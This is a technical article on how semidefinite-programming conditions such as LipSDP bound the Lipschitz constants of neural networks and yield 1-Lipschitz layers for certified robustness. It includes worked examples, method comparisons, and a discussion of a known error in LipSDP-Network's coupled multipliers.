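# Semidefinite-programming conditions as a common source of 1-Lipschitz neural network layers

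## Lipschitz constants, certified radii and matrix inequalities

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For many trained networks, a change to the image too small for a person to notice can alter the prediction. A 1-Lipschitz layer limits this sensitivity by construction, because the distance between any two outputs is never greater than the distance between the inputs they came from. A network made only of such layers has the same property, which makes it possible to compute, for each input, a distance within which no perturbation changes the predicted class.

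In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) derived several of the best-known formulas for 1-Lipschitz layers from a single matrix inequality, of the kind used in semidefinite programming (a branch of convex optimization). Their argument uses a few facts about Lipschitz constants and symmetric matrices.

### The Lipschitz constant and the certified radius

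The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. For example, the function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, while x² has no Lipschitz constant on the real line because its slope is unbounded. A layer is 1-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, showed how this constant yields a guarantee for a classifier. Suppose that at input x the top class i leads the runner-up by a margin m. Add a perturbation δ to the input and let v be the resulting change in the vector of scores, so that ‖v‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The lead of class i over some other class j changes by v_i − v_j. For a vector of fixed length this difference is largest in size when all of the length sits in those two coordinates, in equal amounts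 and with opposite signs, and then it equals √2·‖v‖. The lead therefore stays above zero as long as

‖δ‖ < m/(√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius of the input. For a network with L = 1 and scores of 4.1, 2.7 and 0.3, the margin is 1.4, so no perturbation shorter than 1.4/1.414 ≈ 0.99 can change the class. If L were 10, the same scores would give a radius of only 0.099. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the radius, because it multiplies both m and L by ten.

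The factor √2 is the best possible in general. If the network is the identity map on the plane, then L = 1, and the input (3, 1) has margin 2 and certified radius √2. The nearest point at which the two scores tie is (2, 2), exactly √2 away. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) prove the certificate geometrically. The distance from the score vector to the nearest tie is m/√2, and the scores cannot move that far unless the input moves by at least m/(√2·L).

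A large margin guarantees little robustness without a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a decade of this work, compares two classifiers around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Its Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or roughly 100. The other classifier, which is 1-Lipschitz, certifies a radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

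As Brau and colleagues describe the field, this approach is attractive because it takes little computation. Complete verification, which always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, is NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every large network. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, works with any model, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. When a network's Lipschitz constant is known, certification needs only the forward pass that produces the prediction. The remaining task is to build networks whose constant is known and train them to have large margins.

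The certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same near an input, even if that class is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the class. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a stated size of 0.25, the proof requires a margin above 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.35. If the network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and 60 of those have such a margin, its certified accuracy is 60%. The other 20 correctly classified images may also be robust, so 60% is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under the worst perturbations up to that size.

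### Layers in sequence

A network applies its layers one after another, and Lipschitz constants behave simply under this operation. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖x − y‖.

Repeating the step through every layer shows that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants (the product bound). If every layer's constant is at most 1, the network's is too, so a designer can work on one layer at a time and still have a guarantee for the whole network, at any depth.

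The product bound can be very loose for networks trained without regard to their Lipschitz constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with two neurons, y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron has Lipschitz constant 1,000, so the product bound is 1,000,000. But y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the network's true constant is 0.

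Measured gaps are smaller but can still be large. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound exceeded the true constant of an ordinarily trained network by a factor of 39.9. The true factor may be somewhat lower, because they compared the bound with the steepest gradient they could find, which may underestimate the constant. With training that penalized the bound itself, the factor fell to 1.42. Much of the looseness therefore comes from how the network was trained.

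Another remedy is to compute a better bound for an existing network. Fazlyab and colleagues did this with LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds all the layers jointly. For a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues report a product bound of 26.78. *ECLipsE* (2024), a semidefinite method by Xu and Sivaranjani, lowered the bound to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. In a ReLU network, dividing the weights entering a neuron by a positive number and multiplying those leaving it by the same number changes the product bound but not the function. Searching for numbers that reduce the bound brought it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. Choosing a positive diagonal matrix of such numbers therefore achieved slightly more than half of the semidefinite method's improvement, and the same choice is central to the layers that Araujo and colleagues unified.

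A network of 1-Lipschitz layers can have a smaller certified radius than necessary. Suppose one layer multiplies the two coordinates of its input by 1 and ½, and the next multiplies them by ½ and 1. Each layer has Lipschitz constant 1, but together they halve every vector, so the true constant is ½ and the radius certified with L = 1 is half as large as it could be. The guarantee still holds, but the loss explains why designers prefer layers that shrink their inputs as little as possible.

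### Spectral norms and the semidefinite order

The simplest layer is x ↦ Wx + b, with weight matrix W and bias vector b. The bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. This factor is the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖.

Since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx, the Gram matrix WᵀW determines how much W stretches each vector. Its entries are the inner products of the columns of W. For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both columns have squared length 5 and their inner product is 4, so the Gram matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It multiplies (1, 1) by 9 and (1, −1) by 1, and these factors are its eigenvalues. The spectral norm of W is the square root of the larger eigenvalue, here 3.

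Power iteration is the usual way to estimate the norm of a large matrix. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by WᵀW, rescaling as needed, until the vector points along the direction of greatest stretch. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (5, 4) and then (41, 40), which is already close to the direction of (1, 1). The estimate approaches the norm from below, and at (5, 4) the stretch is 2.98, short of the true 3. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping early therefore underestimates L and inflates the certified radius.

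A symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite if xᵀAx ≥ 0 for every vector x. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, d), this holds exactly when a and d are non-negative and ad ≥ b². The matrix with rows (4, −4) and (−4, 4) is positive semidefinite because xᵀAx = 4(x₁ − x₂)². The matrix with rows (3, −4) and (−4, 3) is not, because xᵀAx = −2 at x = (1, 1).

The semidefinite order compares two symmetric matrices through their difference: A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite. The two matrices just tested are 9I − WᵀW and 8I − WᵀW for the example W, where I is the identity matrix. So WᵀW ⪯ 9I is true and WᵀW ⪯ 8I is false. In general

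WᵀW ⪯ tI means that ‖Wx‖² ≤ t‖x‖² for every x, that is, ‖W‖ ≤ √t.

A linear layer with weight matrix W is 1-Lipschitz exactly when WᵀW ⪯ I. The order ⪯ does not rank every pair of matrices, unlike the order on numbers. For example, neither diag(1, 2) nor diag(2, 1) is below the other.

A semidefinite program minimizes a linear expression in some unknowns, subject to the condition that a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite, where the unknowns enter that matrix linearly. A small one can be solved by hand. Keep the same W and look for the diagonal matrix T = diag(t₁, t₂) with the smallest sum t₁ + t₂ such that WᵀW ⪯ T. The two-by-two test requires t₁ ≥ 5, t₂ ≥ 5 and

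(t₁ − 5)(t₂ − 5) ≥ 16.

The choice diag(7, 13) is admissible because 2 × 8 = 16, and its entries sum to 20. The best choice is diag(9, 9), whose entries sum to 18. For larger matrices, a numerical solver can find the global minimum because the set of admissible unknowns is convex, meaning that any point between two admissible points is also admissible.

One more tool allows a passage between large matrix inequalities and smaller ones. Let a symmetric matrix M have block rows (A, B) and (Bᵀ, D), and suppose that D is positive definite, meaning that xᵀDx > 0 for every non-zero x. The Schur complement of D in M is A − BD⁻¹Bᵀ, and M is positive semidefinite exactly when this smaller matrix is. When the blocks are single numbers the proof is to complete the square:

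ax² + 2bxy + dy² = (a − b²/d)x² + d(y + bx/d)².

For any x, we can choose y to make the last term zero, so whether the matrix is positive semidefinite depends on the sign of the Schur complement a − b²/d. The entries of diag(7, 13) − WᵀW are a = 2, b = −4 and d = 8, which give a Schur complement of 2 − 16/8 = 0, so this matrix is only just positive semidefinite. If a were 1, the Schur complement would be −1 and the matrix would not be positive semidefinite.

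In practice, the Schur complement is used to remove products of unknowns. The condition WᵀW ⪯ T is quadratic in W, but it is equivalent to requiring that the matrix with block rows (T, Wᵀ) and (W, I) be positive semidefinite. Both W and T appear linearly in that matrix.

### Activations with slopes between 0 and 1

Between its linear maps a network applies an activation, a scalar function σ that acts on each coordinate separately. Most of the common choices satisfy

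0 ≤ (σ(u) − σ(v))/(u − v) ≤ 1 for all u ≠ v,

so that the line through any two points of the graph has a slope between 0 and 1. Such a function is slope-restricted on [0, 1].

For ReLU, the slope is 1 if neither u nor v is negative, and 0 if neither is positive. If they lie on opposite sides of zero, the slope is between 0 and 1. For −1 and 3, for example, it is (3 − 0)/4 = ¾. For smooth functions, bounding the derivative is enough because, by the mean value theorem, every such slope equals the derivative at some point. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², which is positive and at most 1. The sigmoid s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) has derivative s(1 − s), which is positive and at most ¼. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier literature had given the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1. The interval from 0 to 1 is still valid for the sigmoid,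 but wider than necessary.

Slope restriction is a stronger condition than being 1-Lipschitz. The absolute value is 1-Lipschitz but has slope −1 for negative inputs. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, the stronger condition gives a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant of σ(5x) − σ(3x). If we know only that the slopes of σ lie between −1 and 1, the two terms might reinforce each other, and the best bound is 5 + 3 = 8. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, the terms never change in the same direction, and the bound falls to 5.

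This knowledge also has a form that suits matrix inequalities. A number q lies between 0 and 1 exactly when q² ≤ q, so slope restriction is equivalent to

(σ(u) − σ(v))² ≤ (σ(u) − σ(v))(u − v).

Both sides are quadratic in the differences, as is the squared Lipschitz condition, so one can combine them in a single semidefinite constraint.

### Four derivations of the same guarantee

By 2022 there were several working methods for building 1-Lipschitz layers, but they seemed to have little in common. Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix by its norm, which is estimated by power iteration. Orthogonal layers use matrices that preserve the length of every vector. Almost-orthogonal layers rescale each column of the weight matrix by a factor computed from the Gram matrix. Convex potential layers come from treating a deep network as a continuous-time flow, described by a differential equation,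 and discretizing it in steps that keep the 1-Lipschitz property. Each method had its own proof, and none of the proofs showed why the other methods worked or how to find new ones. The 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues still groups the methods by whether the constraint enters through the loss, the parameters or the optimizer. It places almost-orthogonal and convex potential layers in separate subgroups under parameters, because the first constrain the weights of a linear map and the second build the activation into the layer. Araujo and colleagues had asked in 2023 whether common principles underlay all these methods, and they looked for them in LipSDP, a method designed to estimate the Lipschitz constants of networks that have already been trained.

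## LipSDP, a matrix inequality that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a given network

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so researchers compute upper bounds instead. The product bound takes the least computation, but it uses only the fact that the activation is 1-Lipschitz. LipSDP, a semidefinite program by Fazlyab and colleagues, uses the activation's slope restriction and applies it to every neuron at once.

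### The condition for one hidden layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b) + c,

and two inputs x and y. Let d = x − y be the difference between the inputs, and let z = σ(W₁x + b) − σ(W₁y + b) be the resulting difference between the outputs of the hidden neurons. The biases cancel in every other difference. The input to neuron i changes by (W₁d)ᵢ, its output changes by zᵢ, and the output of the network changes by W₂z. The slope restriction then gives one inequality per neuron:

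zᵢ((W₁d)ᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0.

The next step is to multiply the inequality for neuron i by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is any non-negative number, and to add up the results. With the λᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, called the multiplier, the sum is

2zᵀΛ(W₁d − z) ≥ 0.

This holds for every pair of inputs and every choice of non-negative weights. The goal is a different inequality, ‖W₂z‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖², which would make √ρ an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. To connect the two, look for a number ρ and a multiplier Λ such that

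ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂z‖² ≥ 2zᵀΛ(W₁d − z) for all vectors d and z.

If such a pair exists, the right-hand side is non-negative whenever d and z come from the network, so the left-hand side is too, and the bound follows. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives a quadratic expression in d and z. It is non-negative for all vectors exactly when the matrix with block rows

(ρI, −W₁ᵀΛ) and (−ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂)

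is positive semidefinite. This is the LipSDP condition for one hidden layer. (Fazlyab and colleagues write the same matrix with the opposite sign and call the multiplier T.) Both ρ and Λ enter it linearly, so minimizing ρ is a semidefinite program with n + 1 unknowns.

The condition must hold for all vectors d and z, including pairs that the network could never produce, so the smallest √ρ it certifies may be larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Control theorists call replacing several constraints with one weighted sum the S-procedure, and Kuang and colleagues describe it as "lossy" in this setting.

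The loss never makes LipSDP worse than the product bound. Set Λ = ‖W₂‖²I and ρ = ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖², which is the square of the product bound. Since ‖W₁d‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖‖d‖ and ‖W₂z‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖‖z‖,

ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂z‖² − 2zᵀΛ(W₁d − z) ≥ ‖W₂‖²‖W₁d − z‖² ≥ 0.

The semidefinite program therefore has a feasible point that gives the product bound, so its minimum is no larger than that bound. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the same is true at any depth.

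### An example with two neurons

The network f(x) = σ(2x + b₁) − σ(x + b₂) has weight matrices W₁, the column (2, 1), and W₂, the row (1, −1). Their norms are √5 and √2, so the product bound is √10 ≈ 3.16.

Now take Λ = diag(1, 2). The LipSDP matrix has rows (ρ, −2, −2), (−2, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, 3). The Schur complement of its lower-right two-by-two block is ρ − 4, so the smallest admissible ρ is 4 and the certified bound is 2. Written out, the certificate is an identity that anyone can check by expanding it:

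4d² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 2z₁(2d − z₁) + 4z₂(d − z₂) + (2d − z₁ − z₂)² + 2z₂².

The first two terms on the right come from the two neurons' inequalities, with weights 2λ₁ = 2 and 2λ₂ = 4, and the other two are squares. None of the terms can be negative, so the output never changes by more than 2|d|.

The bound improves because, as in σ(5x) − σ(3x), the two terms cannot reinforce each other. The slope of f is 2s₁ − s₂, with s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1, so it lies between −1 and 2. The product bound also covers activations with slopes down to −1, for which the slope of f can reach 3, so it cannot go below 3 for these weights.

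Giving each neuron its own weight in Λ also tightens the bound. The product bound corresponds to Λ = 2I with ρ = 10. Keeping Λ = 2I but lowering ρ as far as the condition allows gives ρ = 5.5, a bound of about 2.35. The best multiple of the identity, roughly 1.32I, gives a bound of about 2.08, and reaching 2 requires unequal weights.

If the activation's slopes lie in another interval [α, β], the inequality for neuron i becomes (zᵢ − α(W₁d)ᵢ)(zᵢ − β(W₁d)ᵢ) ≤ 0, and the rest of the derivation is the same apart from a few extra terms. For the sigmoid, whose slopes never exceed ¼, the certified bound in the example drops from 2 to ½.

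### What the bound loses by leaving out the biases

The value 2 is exact for some biases. If σ is ReLU, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = −1, the second neuron is inactive for x between 0 and 1, so f(x) = 2x there. But if both biases are zero, f(x) = x for positive x and 0 for negative x, so the true constant is 1. The LipSDP matrix does not contain b₁ or b₂, so both networks get the same bound, which must be at least 2.

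The gap can be much wider than a factor of two. Kuang and colleagues construct a layer of n ReLU neurons that all receive x with weight 1 and whose outputs are summed with alternating signs. If all biases equal 1, the neurons cancel in pairs and the function is zero everywhere. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only half of the neurons are active between x = −1 and x = 1, and the function has slope −n/2 there. In both cases the product bound is n and the best LipSDP bound is n/2, which is exact for the alternating biases but not for the equal biases, where the true constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues add that this kind of loss can occur in every layer, so the looseness may grow exponentially with depth.

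If a guarantee for a limited region of inputs is enough, the bound can take the biases into account through the slopes. Over a bounded region, the input to a ReLU neuron stays within an interval whose position depends on the bias. The slope is always 1 if the interval is entirely positive and always 0 if it is entirely negative. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) finds the intervals by propagating the bounds on the input through the network, layer by layer. In the example with zero biases, any x between 1 and 2 activates both neurons, so f(x) = x there and the bound for that region is 1.

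*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies local slope bounds to a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid, to bound how much its predictions can change with the input. Xu and Sivaranjani, who developed ECLipsE, gave each neuron its own slope range in a later version, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, published in 2026. Local slope bounds are less useful for guarantees over all inputs because, as the region grows, the intervals widen, more neurons can be either active or inactive, and their slope ranges return to [0, 1].

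A global bound that accounts for such effects seems to need more computation. Kuang and colleagues describe *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, October 2026) as placing an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program to reduce some of the looseness from causes such as inactive neurons and biases.

### Deeper networks, and three versions of the method

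With more hidden layers, the derivation gains one group of neuron inequalities per layer. Let z₁ and z₂ now be the vectors of output changes in the first and second hidden layers. The inputs to the second layer change by W₂z₁, so its neurons contribute 2z₂ᵀΛ₂(W₂z₁ − z₂) ≥ 0. For two hidden layers and an output matrix W₃, the condition is that the matrix with block rows

(ρI, −W₁ᵀΛ₁, 0),

(−Λ₁W₁, 2Λ₁, −W₂ᵀΛ₂),

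(0, −Λ₂W₂, 2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃)

be positive semidefinite. A further layer adds a block row and a block column of the same kind. The matrix is block-tridiagonal: its only non-zero blocks lie on the diagonal or next to it, because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. All the multipliers are unknowns of one program, so the solver can use the cancellation in one layer when it sets the weights in another.

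Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP, which differ in how much freedom the multiplier has. They timed two of the versions on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Version | Multiplier | Unknowns in the multiplier | One hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Network | Weights for single neurons and for all pairs | Grows with the square of the number of neurons | – | – |
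| LipSDP-Neuron | One weight per neuron | One per neuron | 735 s | 708 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | One weight per layer | One per layer | 473 s | 216 s |

On networks with a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 and 735 seconds for 3,000, so doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the time by about nine. LipSDP-Layer took almost two-thirds as long, even though it has only one weight to find in such a network. Most of the computation time therefore comes from the size of the matrix, which has a row for every input and every hidden neuron.

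Fazlyab and colleagues split the network with 500 hidden layers, which has 50,000 hidden neurons, into parts of five layers, bounded each part separately and multiplied the results. Run time then grows roughly in proportion to depth, and the parts can run in parallel. But the method uses the product bound at every cut, so it does not account for cancellation between one part and the next.

On networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to a test accuracy above 97%, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than CPLip, a method by Combettes and Pesquet, and SeqLip, by Virmaux and Scaman. The researchers also compared their results with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, and concluded that LipSDP's bound was very close to the true constant.

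The norm of the product is not always a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. In Kuang and colleagues' chain of two neurons with weights 1,000 and −1,000, the norm is 1,000,000 but the true constant is 0. The norm is still a lower bound on any value that LipSDP can certify, because the condition must cover every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity function. The small gap is therefore evidence that the LipSDP bound is close to the worst case over all activations and biases that the condition allows, but the true constants of these particular networks could be lower.

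### The error in the coupled multipliers

LipSDP-Network was supposed to be the most accurate version. In addition to a weight for each neuron, its multiplier contains a non-negative weight for each pair of neurons i and j, multiplied by the matrix (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, where eᵢ is the i-th unit vector. Write vᵢ for the change in the input to neuron i. The extra term for neurons 1 and 2 then relies on the inequality

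(z₁ − z₂)² ≤ (z₁ − z₂)(v₁ − v₂).

It looks like the slope restriction, and the reasoning behind it was that both neurons apply the same activation. But the slope restriction compares two points on one graph, whereas z₁ − z₂ involves four points, a start and an end for each neuron. The inequality is false in general. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The input of one neuron rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The input of the other rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. Then z₁ − z₂ = −1 and v₁ − v₂ = 0.5, and the inequality would require 1 ≤ −0.5. (The value of the full quadratic expression is −3 for these numbers, not −2 as printed in the paper, but either value disproves the claim that it is never negative.)

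A second counterexample shows how badly the resulting bound can fail. Pauli and colleagues chose a network that simplifies to

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − ½,

which follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2 with an error of at most 0.0843. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. In their parametrization both hidden neurons have the same incoming weight, so v₁ = v₂ for any two inputs. The false inequality then reduces to (z₁ − z₂)² ≤ 0, which would mean that the two neurons always change by the same amount. Since the network's output depends only on the difference between the neurons, it would never change at all. LipSDP-Network accordingly accepts every positive ρ, however small, for a function that visibly rises and falls. With the diagonal multiplier Λ = I the condition certifies 1, which is correct and close to the true value. The product bound is 2.

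In the original proof, Fazlyab and colleagues fix an input and study changes from it, so they describe neuron i by the shifted activation δ ↦ σ(uᵢ + δ) − σ(uᵢ), where uᵢ is the neuron's input before the change. They then mistakenly apply a lemma about a single function acting on all coordinates. The shifted activations are the same function only if all the uᵢ are equal, and in general they are not.

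A diagonal multiplier avoids the problem because each of its terms involves only one neuron. The term is that neuron's slope restriction, which holds between any two of its inputs, and a sum of true inequalities with non-negative weights is also true. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are therefore valid, and the accuracy comparisons and run times above are unaffected because they concern only these two. Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem with a diagonal multiplier and used it to train networks. However, the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still defines the multiplier by reference to the original lemma, which includes the coupled set, so implementations based on that definition should use only its diagonal members.

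### How much comes from rescaling

In the two-neuron example, the multiplier both weights the neurons relative to each other and uses the fact that slopes are never negative. Rescaling the weights around each ReLU neuron achieves only the first of these. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by √2 and multiplying its outgoing weight by √2 gives both weight matrices the norm √3, which lowers the product bound from 3.16 to 3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other choice of factors gives a lower product bound. The remaining reduction, from 3 to 2, depends on the signs of the slopes.

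For activations other than ReLU the rescaled network is a different function, but the rescaled bound still holds for the original one. Where f is differentiable, its derivative is W₂SW₁, where S is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. Diagonal matrices commute, so for any positive diagonal matrix D

W₂SW₁ = (W₂D)S(D⁻¹W₁),

and the norm of this matrix is at most ‖W₂D‖‖D⁻¹W₁‖.

LipSDP-Neuron does not need this preparation. If D rescales the network, replacing Λ by DΛD gives a certificate with the same ρ, so the minimum stays the same. This fails for LipSDP-Layer, because DΛD is usually not a multiple of the identity even when Λ is. A poor scaling of the weights can therefore loosen the LipSDP-Layer bound as well as the product bound.

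In the MNIST experiment by Kuang and colleagues, rescaling alone achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement on the product bound. They used stochastic gradient descent to train a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and ten outputs to 97% test accuracy. They then minimized the product bound over the 200 rescaling factors with a standard quasi-Newton method. They also report that the rescaled product bound nearly matches the semidefinite bounds in other cases, such as when they trained the network with an adaptive optimizer. These results come from a few small networks, and the proportion can be much lower. In the two-neuron example, rescaling provides only 0.16 of a total reduction of 1.16.

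### Bounds that scale to larger networks

Since the LipSDP matrix is block-tridiagonal, it is possible to test it one layer at a time by taking Schur complements from the input onwards. ECLipsE is built on this recursion. It is simplest to write after dividing all the multipliers by ρ, so that diag(1, 2) in the example, where ρ = 4, becomes diag(¼, ½). Start with M₀ = I, and for each hidden layer k choose a diagonal Λₖ and compute

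Mₖ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ,

choosing Λₖ so that Mₖ is positive definite. Kuang and colleagues explain what the recursion means. Each Mₖ defines a way of measuring the size of a change in layer k, namely zₖᵀMₖzₖ, and by this measure a change never grows from one layer to the next:

zₖᵀMₖzₖ ≤ zₖ₋₁ᵀMₖ₋₁zₖ₋₁, where z₀ = d.

The certified bound is the square root of ‖WM⁻¹Wᵀ‖, where W is the output matrix and M is the last matrix in the recursion. The product bound carries only the largest possible stretch so far from layer to layer, while the recursion carries a matrix that also records the directions in which the stretch is smaller. In the example, M₁ has rows (¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¾), and the bound is again √4 = 2.

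Each matrix is now only as large as a layer, but the multipliers are no longer chosen jointly across layers. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces this program with the formula Λₖ = I/‖WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ‖, so it needs no solver. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments, while ECLipsE-Fast's are typically looser.

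The two-neuron example shows why. ECLipsE-Fast chooses Λ₁ = I/5 and obtains 2.35. It makes the largest eigenvalue of M₁⁻¹ as small as possible, but the final bound depends on WM₁⁻¹Wᵀ, and the formula for Λ₁ takes no account of the output matrix W. Syed and Hu identified this weakness and looked for other formulas. For an invertible Λₖ, the requirement that Mₖ be positive definite is equivalent to

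Λₖ⁻¹ ≻ ½WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ,

where ≻ means that the difference is positive definite. Any diagonal matrix that lies above the right-hand side in this sense leads to a valid bound, and there are several ways to write one down. One is to multiply the choice of ECLipsE-Fast by a number c between 0 and 2. Another divides c by the sum of the absolute values in each row of WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ and uses the results as the entries of Λₖ. A third, which Syed and Hu call ECLipsE-Shift, keeps the diagonal of the matrix on the right-hand side and uses a spectral norm only for what is left.

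For the two-neuron example, the row-sum formula happens to give the optimal multiplier. W₁W₁ᵀ has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), with sums 6 and 3, so c = 1.5 gives Λ₁ = diag(¼, ½) and a bound of 2. No formula is best for every network. Syed and Hu tested their formulas on four MNIST networks that Xu and Sivaranjani had used, with 100 to 400 neurons per layer. ECLipsE-Shift gave the lowest bound on all four, between 3% and 8% below ECLipsE-Fast. For the network with 100 neurons per layer, the bound fell from 18.79 to 17.32. The row-sum formula gave a higher bound than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four networks.

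On randomly generated networks, the ranking of the methods changed. For 100 layers of 100 neurons, the row-sum formula lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64, while ECLipsE-Shift barely improved on ECLipsE-Fast, and a version of the row-sum formula with additional scaling factors raised the bound to 91.33. The best value of c also varied, as setting c = 1.3 in the first formula helped on the MNIST networks but made the bounds larger on the random ones. These comparisons use ECLipsE-Fast as the baseline, so they don't measure how far the new bounds are from the LipSDP optimum. Syed and Hu recommend computing all the bounds over a range of values of c and keeping the smallest, which is safe because each is a valid upper bound.

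## Why the inequality is hard to impose during training

LipSDP starts from a trained network and finds a multiplier that certifies a bound. To train a network under a prescribed bound, an optimizer must find the weights as well, so the inequality contains a product of two unknowns, the weights and the multiplier.

### Convex in the weights or in the multiplier, but not in both

For one hidden layer, the LipSDP matrix contains the block 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂, which is quadratic in W₂. A Schur complement removes the square. The condition becomes that the matrix with block rows

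(ρI, −W₁ᵀΛ, 0),

(−ΛW₁, 2Λ, −W₂ᵀ),

(0, −W₂, I)

be positive semidefinite. For fixed weights, this matrix is linear in ρ and Λ. For fixed Λ, it is linear in ρ, W₁ and W₂, so the admissible weights form a convex set. Pauli and colleagues, who trained networks with this form, point out that it needs a lower slope limit of 0. With a positive lower limit, the constraint is not convex in the weights even for fixed Λ. If Λ and W₁ are both free, the product ΛW₁ destroys joint convexity.

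A single neuron shows how. Let f(x) = vσ(wx + b) and ask for a Lipschitz bound of 1, so ρ = 1. The multiplier is one number λ, and the condition reduces to

λ²w² + v² ≤ 2λ.

For fixed w and v, the solutions form an interval of values of λ, and for fixed λ, they fill an ellipse in the plane of w and v. Both sets are convex, but the set of all solutions (w, v, λ) is not. It contains (2, ½, ¼) and (½, 2, 4) but not their midpoint (1.25, 1.25, 2.125), where the left-hand side is about 8.62 and the right-hand side is 4.25. No other λ would satisfy the inequality for w = v = 1.25, because with ReLU this neuron has slope 1.25² ≈ 1.56 and is not 1-Lipschitz. Solving the quadratic for λ shows that a suitable multiplier exists exactly when |wv| ≤ 1, and this region, bounded by hyperbolas, is not convex. The set of 1-Lipschitz networks is therefore itself nonconvex, so a sharper certificate would not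 remove the difficulty.

One workaround is to fix λ in advance. With λ = 1, the admissible weights fill the disc w² + v² ≤ 2, which excludes (2, ½). For ReLU, this doesn't exclude any functions, since (1, 1) gives the same function as (2, ½) once the bias is rescaled. The same holds at any width and depth, because a suitable rescaling turns any positive multiplier into any other. For tanh, fixing λ does exclude some functions. For example, ½tanh(2x) has a maximum slope of 1, but its weights satisfy the inequality only when λ = ¼. With λ = 1 and v = ½, w can be at most 1.32, which limits the slope to 0.66.

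Another approach is to change variables. Writing u = λw turns the condition into u² + v² ≤ 2λ, which is jointly convex in u, v and λ. In larger networks, the product ΛW₁ replaces u. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) obtained joint convexity for recurrent networks and noted that penalty, barrier or projection methods can then handle the constraint easily. But the network still computes with w = u/λ, so the substitution moves the nonlinearity from the constraint into the training loss. The loss was already nonconvex, so this may do little harm. Keeping the weights inside the set still takes computation at every step.

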